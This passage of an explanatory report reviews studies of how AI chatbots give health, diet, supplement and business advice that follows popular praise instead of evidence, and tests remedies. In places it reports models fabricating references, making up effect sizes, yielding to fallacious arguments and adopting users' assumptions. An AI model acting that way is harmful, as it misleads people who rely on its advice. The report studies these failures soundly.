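Copilot endorsed supplements about three to four times as often as ChatGPT with GPT-4, although both relied on that model. The difference most likely came from the web pages Copilot's searches found. Of the 3,081 links in its answers, 61% led to blogs and other unregulated medical websites, and 1.5% led to government sites. Liu and colleagues classed 27% of the links as verified sources, but these included the websites of food and drug manufacturers. Koopman and Zuccon found that models accept more myths after reading a passage that supports them, and Copilot's results suggest that an ordinary web search can have a similar effect. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Microsoft also gave Copilot its own instructions and settings.

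The physicians' ratings are also open to dispute. The compiled studies ranged from pooled analyses to animal experiments, and "uncertain" might be a better answer than "not effective" for a supplement that nobody has tested properly. The researchers also asked each question only once per system or mode. Most importantly, every supplement was a best-seller, so the results can't show whether models favor popular supplements over obscure ones. Adding 30 little-known supplements with similar evidence would directly test whether praise influences the models' advice.

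### Why vaccines and cancer fare better

In the audit, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Copilot's answers about supplements were also most accurate for cancer. This may be because the text on these subjects is more uniform and authoritative. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found that four chatbots linked to pages from bodies such as the World Health Organization and invented no sources. In Copilot's answers about supplements, about 55% of the links for cancer went to unregulated medical websites, compared with about 70% for obesity and constipation. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of Japanese newspapers that found no advertisements promoting supplements as effective against cancer.

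A second possible cause is that the evidence is clearer for vaccines than for diets. Large vaccine studies give consistent answers, so a model that weighed the research would do better on vaccines. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the first, because clear evidence tends to make writers agree.

Copilot's answers offer limited evidence on this question. The physicians found no supplement effective against cancer and only one effective against high blood pressure, so there was little reason to endorse supplements for either. Yet Copilot called supplements effective in 17% of its answers about cancer and 61% of those about high blood pressure. Differences in what people write more plausibly explain the gap between the two conditions than differences in the evidence. ChatGPT's accuracy also varied by condition, but chance could explain the variation.

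The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how researchers invented an illness called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by too much screen time, and posted fabricated studies of it online. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning it to users who described their symptoms. No evidence supported the illness, but presumably nothing online contradicted it at first, and chatbots can apparently give a confident answer when all the available text agrees. Their speed in picking it up suggests that they found the studies through web searches, so the case may reveal little about what models learn in training.

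The third explanation is targeted safety training. Developers have good reason to make models especially careful about vaccines and cancer, where bad advice can kill. Meta AI's refusal to answer a question about alternatives to chemotherapy may result from such training. OpenAI has since worked with more than 250 physicians on its models' answers, and Meta with more than 1,000 on health training data. But Meta announced its improved model in April 2026, too late to affect the audit. An early version of ChatGPT was already 96.9% accurate on 13 questions about cancer myths in *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*. The questions came from a public page of the US National Cancer Institute, so the model may have learned the answers from that page or similar ones.

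Testing base models on both vaccines and nutrition would show how much of the difference comes from later training. To separate the influence of text from that of evidence, researchers could ask about topics where the two differ, such as dietary advice that official websites repeat on thin evidence and a well-tested treatment that bloggers constantly dispute. A model guided by agreement in the text rather than by evidence would be too sure of the dietary advice and too doubtful of the treatment.

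### Weight-loss menus for teenagers

A meal plan can show what kind of diet a model tends to recommend, even if the plan doesn't name one. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked the free versions of five chatbots for three-day weight-loss plans. The prompts were written in Turkish as if by four 15-year-olds: an overweight boy, an obese boy, an overweight girl and an obese girl. They gave age, height and weight but no calorie target. A dietitian wrote a one-day plan for each teenager as a reference.

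| | Dietitian's plans, share of energy | Chatbots' plans, share of energy | Average difference in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 44–46% | 32–36% | 115 g less |
| Fat | 36–37% | 42–45% | 16 g less |
| Protein | 18–20% | 22–24% | 20 g less |

The chatbots' plans averaged 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's, about the energy in a full meal. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* reports that the chatbots recommended too much protein and fat, but this is true only as a share of energy, since their plans contained smaller amounts of both than the dietitian's. The study itself at one point describes the protein difference as an increase, which contradicts its results.

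The reference plans are also debatable. The dietitian worked from US ranges for ages 4 to 18, which allow 10% to 30% of energy from protein and 25% to 35% from fat. The chatbots' plans were within the protein range, and the dietitian's plans were slightly above the limit for fat. The shortfall in energy is the more serious problem, because a teenager who eats far too little risks poor growth and disordered eating.

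The request to lose weight probably explains part of that shortfall. The dietitian cut about 500 kcal a day for the two obese teenagers but made no cut for the two overweight ones, because the guidelines advise holding an overweight teenager's weight steady or slowing its rise. A chatbot that started from the same energy needs and cut 500 kcal for all four would have recommended an average of 250 kcal a day less than the dietitian. That would have followed the user's request, but a good adviser would have questioned it.

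The makeup of the missing food is a better clue to the influence of fashion. The chatbots' meals had 115 g less carbohydrate than the dietitian's, which at 4 kcal per gram accounts for about 460 of the missing 695 kcal. If the chatbots' meals had been smaller portions of the dietitian's, carbohydrate would have made up about 45% of the shortfall, or 78 g. Smaller portions therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the missing carbohydrate, and a shift away from carbohydrate accounts for the other third.

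That shift matches the low-carbohydrate diets that are popular for weight loss. Bilen and colleagues suggest that such diets dominate online writing and so influence the models, but they did not test this. They also cite an earlier study by Özlü Karahan and Kenger, in which GPT-4o's weight-management menus got about 23% of their energy from carbohydrate, compared with 52% in dietitians' menus. The few trials they cite in young people found no difference in weight loss between low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets when both restricted calories. If that is right, the evidence on weight loss doesn't favor low-carbohydrate diets, and the models could be recommending them because they are popular.

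Dobrowolski's study tested chatbots without any request to lose weight. In May 2026, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Copilot each planned 35 days of meals at 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal for a healthy young adult of normal weight. The menus still fell short of the target by 284 to 546 kcal, depending on the chatbot and the target. The chatbots seem to miscount calories, and Dobrowolski suggests that they often left out cooking fat, so neither fashion nor a wish to lose weight is needed to explain the shortfall. A similar fault could account for much of the shortfall in the teenagers' plans.

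In these menus, by contrast, carbohydrate supplied 54% to 59% of the energy and fat 22% to 28%, nearly the opposite of a low-carbohydrate diet. Models therefore don't always favour low-carbohydrate diets, and the words "weight loss" may prompt them to. However, Dobrowolski also asked for cheap, environmentally friendly meals that followed Polish guidelines, which could easily have led to more bread and potatoes. The people, the cuisine and most of the models also differed.

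Protein is another fashionable nutrient, and it supplied more than 20% of the energy in both studies. In the teenagers' plans, its share was high only because the plans cut other foods more than protein. In ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal menus, protein would still have supplied about 20% if fat and carbohydrate had made up all the missing energy. That share exceeds the WHO's range of 10% to 15% but would be well within the US range for teenagers.

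A cleaner experiment would use one model, one imaginary person and one calorie target, and change only whether the prompt asks for weight loss or healthy eating. If the model recommended less carbohydrate for weight loss, that would show that the goal leads it towards a low-carbohydrate diet. To find out whether praise for such diets is the reason, researchers could repeat the experiment with models trained on text from years when low-fat diets were more popular.

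### Popular diets and newer models

Researchers have also compared models' advice on popular diets with official guidelines. Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, put 30 questions about diet and heart disease to GPT-4o, Perplexity and Llama 3 in 2024. The topics included ketogenic diets (which contain very little carbohydrate), intermittent fasting and red meat. Three reviewers compared the answers with the American Heart Association's guidelines:

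| Model | Appropriateness (0 to 1) | Harm (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The scores are poor, especially since the prompt told the models to answer as a dietitian and cite the association. But they are averages over 30 questions, so they don't show whether the models overrated fashionable diets or gave incomplete answers. No published study appears to have rated popular diets using systematic reviews, measured how much praise each diet receives, and checked whether the ratings or the praise better predict models' recommendations.

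Newer models generally give better nutrition advice. In *Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling*, Hruška, Jílková and colleagues (2026) had ten experts rate the advice that 2025 and 2026 versions of five model families gave to four imaginary patients. Most families improved, ChatGPT and DeepSeek the most. The models were still weakest at fitting the advice to the patient, and all of them tended to assume a Western diet. This assumption probably reflects how common Western diets are in their training text rather than evidence that Western food is healthier.

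*Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* tested models' advice for women who run marathons recreationally. GPT-5.3 Instant mentioned caffeine, nitrate and beta-alanine in all ten of its answers about supplements. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned caffeine in every answer, nitrate in five and beta-alanine in seven. Researchers have studied all three supplements extensively, but the best evidence for beta-alanine concerns intense efforts lasting a few minutes, not marathons. A model may therefore mention beta-alanine because it is prominent in writing about sport, though mentioning a supplement doesn't necessarily mean recommending it.

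Other recent results are mixed. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* examined diet plans for people with a hormonal disorder and found warning signs in plans from every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest average rating for clinical appropriateness. Some recent models also still invent references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated, while Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

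*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested chatbots' answers about a wrist injury, a subject with less commercial promotion. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in 4 of 11 answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none. Eleven answers are too few to show that a model is reliable, since a model that made such statements in 20% of its answers would still make none in a set of 11 about 9% of the time.

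These results can't show how much models have improved since Tiller's audit, because the questions were different. Asking current models the same 50 questions would allow a direct comparison. Adding a neutral version of each question, such as "Is raw milk good for you?", would show how many of the errors come from accepting the user's assumption.

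## Ways to correct the bias and what each achieves

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. A manager choosing between the morning circle and the double count could tell the model to challenge the assumptions in the question, argue for the less fashionable practice, assess each practice separately, or set out the evidence before recommending anything. Any of these instructions may change the answer, but not necessarily for the better.

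Take a model that always picks the praised option, and 100 pairs of options, of which 30 are discordant. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Correct on the 70 other pairs | Correct on the 30 discordant pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Reverses 40% of all choices | 42 | 12 | 54% |
| Reverses 60% of choices on discordant pairs and 10% on the others | 63 | 18 | 81% |

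A researcher who tested only discordant pairs would think that both special prompts improve the advice, although one makes it much worse. With this mix of pairs, a prompt helps only if it reverses choices on discordant pairs more than about 2.3 times (70 ÷ 30) as often as on the others.

Few tests include both questions that contain a false assumption and questions that don't. When Richter and colleagues told models to correct unsupported assumptions, errors about neuromyths fell by more than half, but every question contained a false assumption. In the trendslop trials, new prompts strengthened or weakened most of the models' preferences, but nobody had established which strategy was right for each company.

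### Arguing, separating and asking for evidence

Models can argue for almost anything, so telling one to argue for the less fashionable option will nearly always produce an argument. Koopman and Zuccon's models wrote passages in favour of popular myths, and most of the models then accepted more of those myths. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fallacious arguments could make models abandon correct factual answers. It used only questions that the model had answered correctly and on which it had not accepted a false claim presented without an argument. After three rounds of argument on one question set, GPT-4 had avoided the wrong answer 71% of the time on average, but only 39% of the time when the arguments appealed to authority. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90%.

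These models are older and the questions were factual, but a model that gives way to bad arguments may abandon a well-supported option after arguing against it. It seems safer to ask for the best case for each option and for the evidence that would decide between them, though no published study appears to have tested this on discordant pairs.

Assessing options separately has better support. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a firm keeps. One source described a study of 2,400 customers with a 95% interval 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample that size would really give an interval more than 50 times wider. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, each model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

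In the group chat, the same flaw did little to reduce the source's influence. Across the three subjects tested, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods raised a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of cases about customers, but still endorsed the source in about half of those.

Separate review has drawbacks too. The models also criticised every valid claim, so a manager couldn't tell from their criticism alone which study to trust. They caught a subtler error, a p-value lower than the test could produce, at most 23% of the time. Assessing each option separately doesn't remove the influence of praise either, since a model could still give the morning circle 8 out of 10 for its reputation and the double count 7.

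Pradhan and Goley also tried adding instructions to the group chat. They measured each source's influence as:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A value of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed this one. Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically made little difference. A checklist naming the exact statistical checks had these effects:

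| Model | Impossible statistics, before → after | Valid statistics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

The prompts widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, and in Claude Opus 4.5 it grew from 0.01 to 0.22. But valid evidence lost influence in three models, and impossible evidence gained influence in two. These figures are somewhat more encouraging than Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the prompts produced blanket scepticism rather than discernment. As they point out, the checklist is also unrealistic, because a user would have to know the flaw in advance.

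Asking a model for the evidence before its recommendation works only if the model can judge how strong the evidence is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence for clinical claims on a four-level scale. Their median accuracy was 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states reached 47%, mostly by using the wording of the claims.

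The task was close to impossible, however, because about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and the grade depended on how each trial's estimated risk of bias ranked within the collection. It is hard to infer that rank from a bare claim that a drug lowered blood pressure. Always answering "low" would have scored 49%, slightly better than the classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence about models' knowledge of famous practices, but it is a reason not to trust a grade that a model gives from memory.

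### Giving the model a systematic review

With retrieval, a model can look up evidence instead of relying on memory. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), four open models answered 65 clinical questions by searching two medical databases. The correct answers came from 50 systematic reviews of healthcare that the organisation Cochrane published between July and October 2026. Each model tried each question three times and had to report the effect, its size, the certainty of the evidence and any harms.

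The failure rate was 2.3% for answers from models that had read the review's abstract, compared with 29.8% when the models' searches never found the review. The models chose their own searches, so easier questions could explain part of the difference. But on the 42 questions where a model read the review in only some attempts, scores were still 0.32 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the attempts where it did. All 15 answers that failed after a model read the review would have passed without penalties for citations.

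The models were worse at expressing uncertainty. In 19% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model, the wording did not match the certainty of the evidence, and most of these answers sounded too sure. For example, a model might say that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty and it should have said "may make". In 92% of these cases, the answer stated an acceptable level of certainty elsewhere. Another language model graded the answers against criteria that Gumus drafted, and no physician had yet checked the grades.

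Consumer products do worse on a broader test. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) split the systems' answers into separate facts and compared them with Cochrane reviews. *Precision* is the share of an answer's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. *Recall* is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95.

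Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, scored 0.384, and 56% of them contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, with contradictions in 51% of its answers. Both could have found the relevant reviews online. True statements that the review doesn't mention also lower precision, so a low score doesn't mean that most of an answer is false. Still, the contradictions show that access to reviews doesn't ensure that a system reports them correctly.

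Retrieval also depends on someone having reviewed the evidence. Cochrane covers healthcare, but a manager with a question about packing errors may find only vendors' pages and success stories.

### Weighing the studies without a review

Where no systematic review exists, a model has to draw its own conclusions from the individual studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, but not the reviews. For each of 284 questions, the models had to choose one of five answers: the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, its effect was uncertain, or there were too few data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62.4% of the time.

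The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Accuracy also depended on whether the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the reviewers' answer and 41% of the time when none did. A review can reach an answer that none of its studies supports when several small trials each find nothing clear but show an effect when pooled. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. But the gap partly reflects their method, because they used DeepSeek V3 itself to judge which answer each study supported. Misreading a study could lower both the measured agreement and the model's score.

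A longer prompt included instructions to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. This is close to asking for the evidence before the recommendation, but the models still did worse when the studies disagreed with the review.

Newer models have improved, but not enough to replace reviewers. Jung and colleagues hid the Cochrane reviews from eight systems and let them search the rest of the web. The best system's score, from OpenAI's o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the reviews hidden. The researchers also read 20 logs of systems at work and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 and in finding or selecting it in 6. Some systems overstated very uncertain results or made up effect sizes.

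Gumus's four models also scored much lower with the reviews hidden, between 0.32 and 0.57. Much of that drop came from models running out of steps before answering. On the questions where this happened, doubling the step limit raised two models' average scores by almost 0.3, though most of the gap remained.

### Strong evidence and text that looks like it

A model that can't tell good studies from bad ones may rely on how a document reads. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and measured how often the models' answers agreed with each page. A page's relevance to the question mattered far more than its style. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or made a page slightly less convincing.

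Later work suggests that how evidence looks matters more than this. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred official sources until a less credible source repeated its claim. Plausible descriptions of methods swayed the models that Pradhan and Goley tested, but technical jargon from the wrong field did not. The findings are compatible, because a description of methods and results is highly relevant to a question about a figure, while a list of references may not be. Relevance is still a poor guide for someone seeking advice, because a vendor's page about the morning circle and packing errors can be more relevant to the question than a cautious review of team meetings.

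Some weaknesses in the literature can't be detected from the text. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models on 161 prominent retracted articles. Given the title and abstract, the models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They misclassified only 28 of 34,070 valid articles as retracted. Looking up each article's retraction status online should correct most of these errors, because the information is public.

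Retrieval systems could rank documents by quality as well as relevance. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) used language models to score 4,347 papers on eight aspects of design and reporting, including statistical power, selective reporting and conflicts of interest. The system compares a paper with its registration and protocol, so it can catch problems that can't be seen in the paper alone.

*Med-R³* (2025), which trains models to reason with retrieved medical documents, includes a simpler prompt that ranks documents by six types, from systematic reviews at the top to expert opinion at the bottom. Study type is a crude measure of quality. For example, Nawarathne and colleagues' review of learning styles would outrank a careful trial showing that matching lessons to students' learning styles does not help.

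Schuster and colleagues also offer a method that reduced models' bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences among sources. This could help when a search returns four retellings of one success story, though they tested it on invented facts, not advice.

### Invented trials in product descriptions

Sellers have a reason to fake evidence if models reward it. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested this with skincare products, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. In each set of ten products, one had a well-known brand name such as CeraVe and nine had invented names. When price, rating, number of reviews and description were the same, the models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials.

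But that preference was weak. In head-to-head comparisons, the models chose an invented brand about 97% of the time when it had clearly better specifications, so brand reputation mattered mainly as a tiebreaker. This is fairly good news for advice, because it suggests that models can set reputation aside when the prompt contains a clear reason to.

The researchers then kept the specifications equal and added a sales message to an invented brand's description. With no message, invented brands won about 4% of the time:

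| Message added to the invented brand | Claude | GPT | Gemini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial or other expert authority | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Customer testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with a higher price | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Warning about missing out | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

Sales pressure had little effect on the models' choices, but citing an invented trial made them more likely to choose a product. Chu and Hou estimate that citing the trial had the same effect as adding 0.17 stars to the product's rating. When the claims became more aggressive, Claude's rate of choosing the invented brand fell from 55% to 9%, while GPT's rose to 93% and Gemini's to 100%.

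A claimed trial is some evidence even to a reader who can't check it, and the models had no search tool and nothing else to separate the products. Preferring the product with the claim was therefore somewhat reasonable. But the models should have given the claim much less weight because it came from the seller, and a model able to search could have looked for the trial.

Fake evidence also became less effective as more brands used it. When one brand cited an invented trial, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands made such claims, that share recovered to 94%. Similarly, if every consulting firm says that research supports its method, the claims could stop setting any method apart, and models could go back to relying on reputation.

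### Copying the opinion in a document

Documents often contain a recommendation as well as facts, and a model may copy the recommendation. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested this with 8,868 analyst reports on companies. Each report opens with the analyst's rating of the share as bullish, neutral or bearish. The models read the report with that rating, without it, or with a false rating in its place, and then gave their own.

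GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the opening rating was removed, presumably because the rest of the report supported the same view, and 94.6% of the time when the rating was included. When the researchers inserted a false rating, GPT-5 agreed with it 33.5% of the time. At most 12.6% of its answers could have matched the false rating by coincidence, because that is how often it disagreed with the analyst when no rating was stated. One false sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens therefore changed at least a fifth of its answers. Across all the models, agreement with the false rating ranged from 11% to 60% and averaged about 38%, not the 30% that Hu and Zhao state in their text.

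They tried two remedies. One removes every sentence that contains a word from a standard list of strongly opinionated words. The other is a form of preference training that rewards reasoning that does not rely on the analyst and reaches the rating justified by the share's later performance. To judge the results, they labelled each share by its market-adjusted performance over about 60 trading days after the report. The top 30% were bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the rest neutral.

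| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Analysts | 33.1% |
| GPT-5, opening rating removed | 33.6% |
| GPT-5, opinionated sentences removed | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, opening rating removed | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, opinionated sentences removed | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after preference training | 38.2% |
| Always answering "neutral" | 40% |

Both remedies improved accuracy slightly, but none of the models beat an investor who always answers "neutral". Share prices are hard to predict, so this result is weak evidence of whether the remedies would work on subjects with clearer answers. Still, a model that copies analysts less may not be any better at judging shares.

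The word filter could also remove useful information from documents that give advice. Because it targets emphatic words, it might delete the statement that trials strongly support the double count, which is an opinion about evidence, along with praise such as "an amazing way to energise your team".

### Changing what a model learns

Developers could try to correct the bias in training instead, for example by giving more weight to reliable sources. Return to the corpus of 1,000 passages, in which 900 favour option A and 100 favour option B. Of the 50 passages that cite systematic reviews, 40 favour B. If each of those 50 counted w times, B would draw level with A when:

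60 + 40w = 890 + 10w

This gives a w of about 28. A weight that large would distort much else the model learns, and reviews would still need to outweigh the other text on each subject separately.

Labelling sources by reliability is less drastic, because a label can affect how a model uses a statement without changing how often the statement appears. In experiments on invented facts, models have learned to rely on some labelled sources more than others, but nobody appears to have tested this on advice. The labels would have to come from outside the text, perhaps from quality scores like those in Kurate.

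Another approach rewards a model for judging evidence accurately. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models results from related biology experiments and asked how likely a hypothesis was to be true. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, using this reward:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a direct experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. A model scores higher by giving accurate probabilities than by overstating its confidence. If 70% of similar hypotheses are true, a model that always gives a probability of 70% scores 0.79 on average, while one that always gives 100% scores 0.70.

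Before training, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had average squared errors of 0.25 or more, no better than guessing 50% every time. The best trained version had an error of 0.177. Given one true hypothesis and one false one, it rated the true one higher 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. Telling the untrained models that half the hypotheses were true made their probabilities more realistic but made the models worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

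The skill was fairly specific to each field. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its confidence was still roughly calibrated, but it had lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. A model trained on medical trials might likewise express suitable uncertainty about management techniques without being able to tell which ones work. Training on management itself would need far more data than exists. Each area of biology supplied 32,000 training examples, whereas Vivalt's sample of recent economics experiments contained 862 effects. Igoe and colleagues also tested factual hypotheses rather than advice, so their results don't show whether the model would recommend the option it rated as better supported.

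Developers can also have experts rate answers, as OpenAI and Meta do with physicians. Of the possible remedies, this comes closest to having been tested on advice. Gumus describes HealthBench, a test that scores replies to 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by physicians. But answers could score well because they are clear and safe, and the test doesn't distinguish popular treatments from better-supported ones.

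Experts also disagree. In Jung and colleagues' study, two doctors compared statements with a Cochrane review and agreed 69% of the time on whether the review supported them, contradicted them or did neither. They took about six minutes per statement. Training models on more expert text has not solved the problem either. The medically trained models that Polzak and colleagues tested did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse.

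The choice of experts matters even more outside medicine, since many teachers and HR professionals hold beliefs that research in their own fields contradicts. If they rated answers from experience alone, training would reinforce these popular errors. Giving raters a graded summary of the evidence could prevent some of this.

### Developers' rules on evidence and consensus

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat evidence. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

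Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules could lead to different advice where official sources are wrong. On learning styles, Anthropic's rule clearly allows Claude to contradict a state's study guide for teachers. Under OpenAI's rule, that depends largely on whether the guide counts as a reliable source. Neither rule specifies what to recommend when a technique is popular but untested, which is common in management.

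A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as the rule intends. The models Gumus tested, which came from other developers, often named the right level of certainty and then described the effect too confidently. A model could follow a rule about uncertainty just as superficially, by adding a caveat to an otherwise enthusiastic recommendation.

### The risk of overcorrection

Many popular ideas are sound, because good results attract praise. A model trained to distrust popularity would reject those ideas too, much as the prompt that reversed 40% of all choices did. Training only on debunked myths could teach a model to reject whatever is popular. Adding popular practices that work, such as vaccination, to the training examples would penalise the model for disagreeing automatically.

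Models can be too cautious as well as too confident. In Igoe and colleagues' tests, the leading models underestimated how often hypotheses were true. Gumus examined 17 failed answers from models that couldn't see the review. In 10 of them, the model rated the evidence as less certain than the reviewers had, and in 2 it claimed too much. Polzak and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were reluctant to call an effect uncertain. An instruction to be more sceptical would therefore help in some of these cases and do harm in others.

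Deferring to official guidance avoids some fashions but means repeating any errors in it, such as the advice on learning styles in many US states' study materials for teachers. Tayebi Arasteh's collection provides 395 examples from medicine, each a claim about a practice that was standard until a randomised trial overturned it.

The conclusions of even the best reviews can change. Of Gumus's 65 questions, 29 had an earlier Cochrane review whose conclusion could be compared with the new one, and the conclusion had changed on 11 of them. A model that deferred to the earlier reviews would have been out of date on those 11 questions and right on the other 18. Deference is probably still a good default for someone who can't assess the studies. A model can reduce the risk of giving outdated advice by stating the date of the guidance it relies on and checking for large trials published since.
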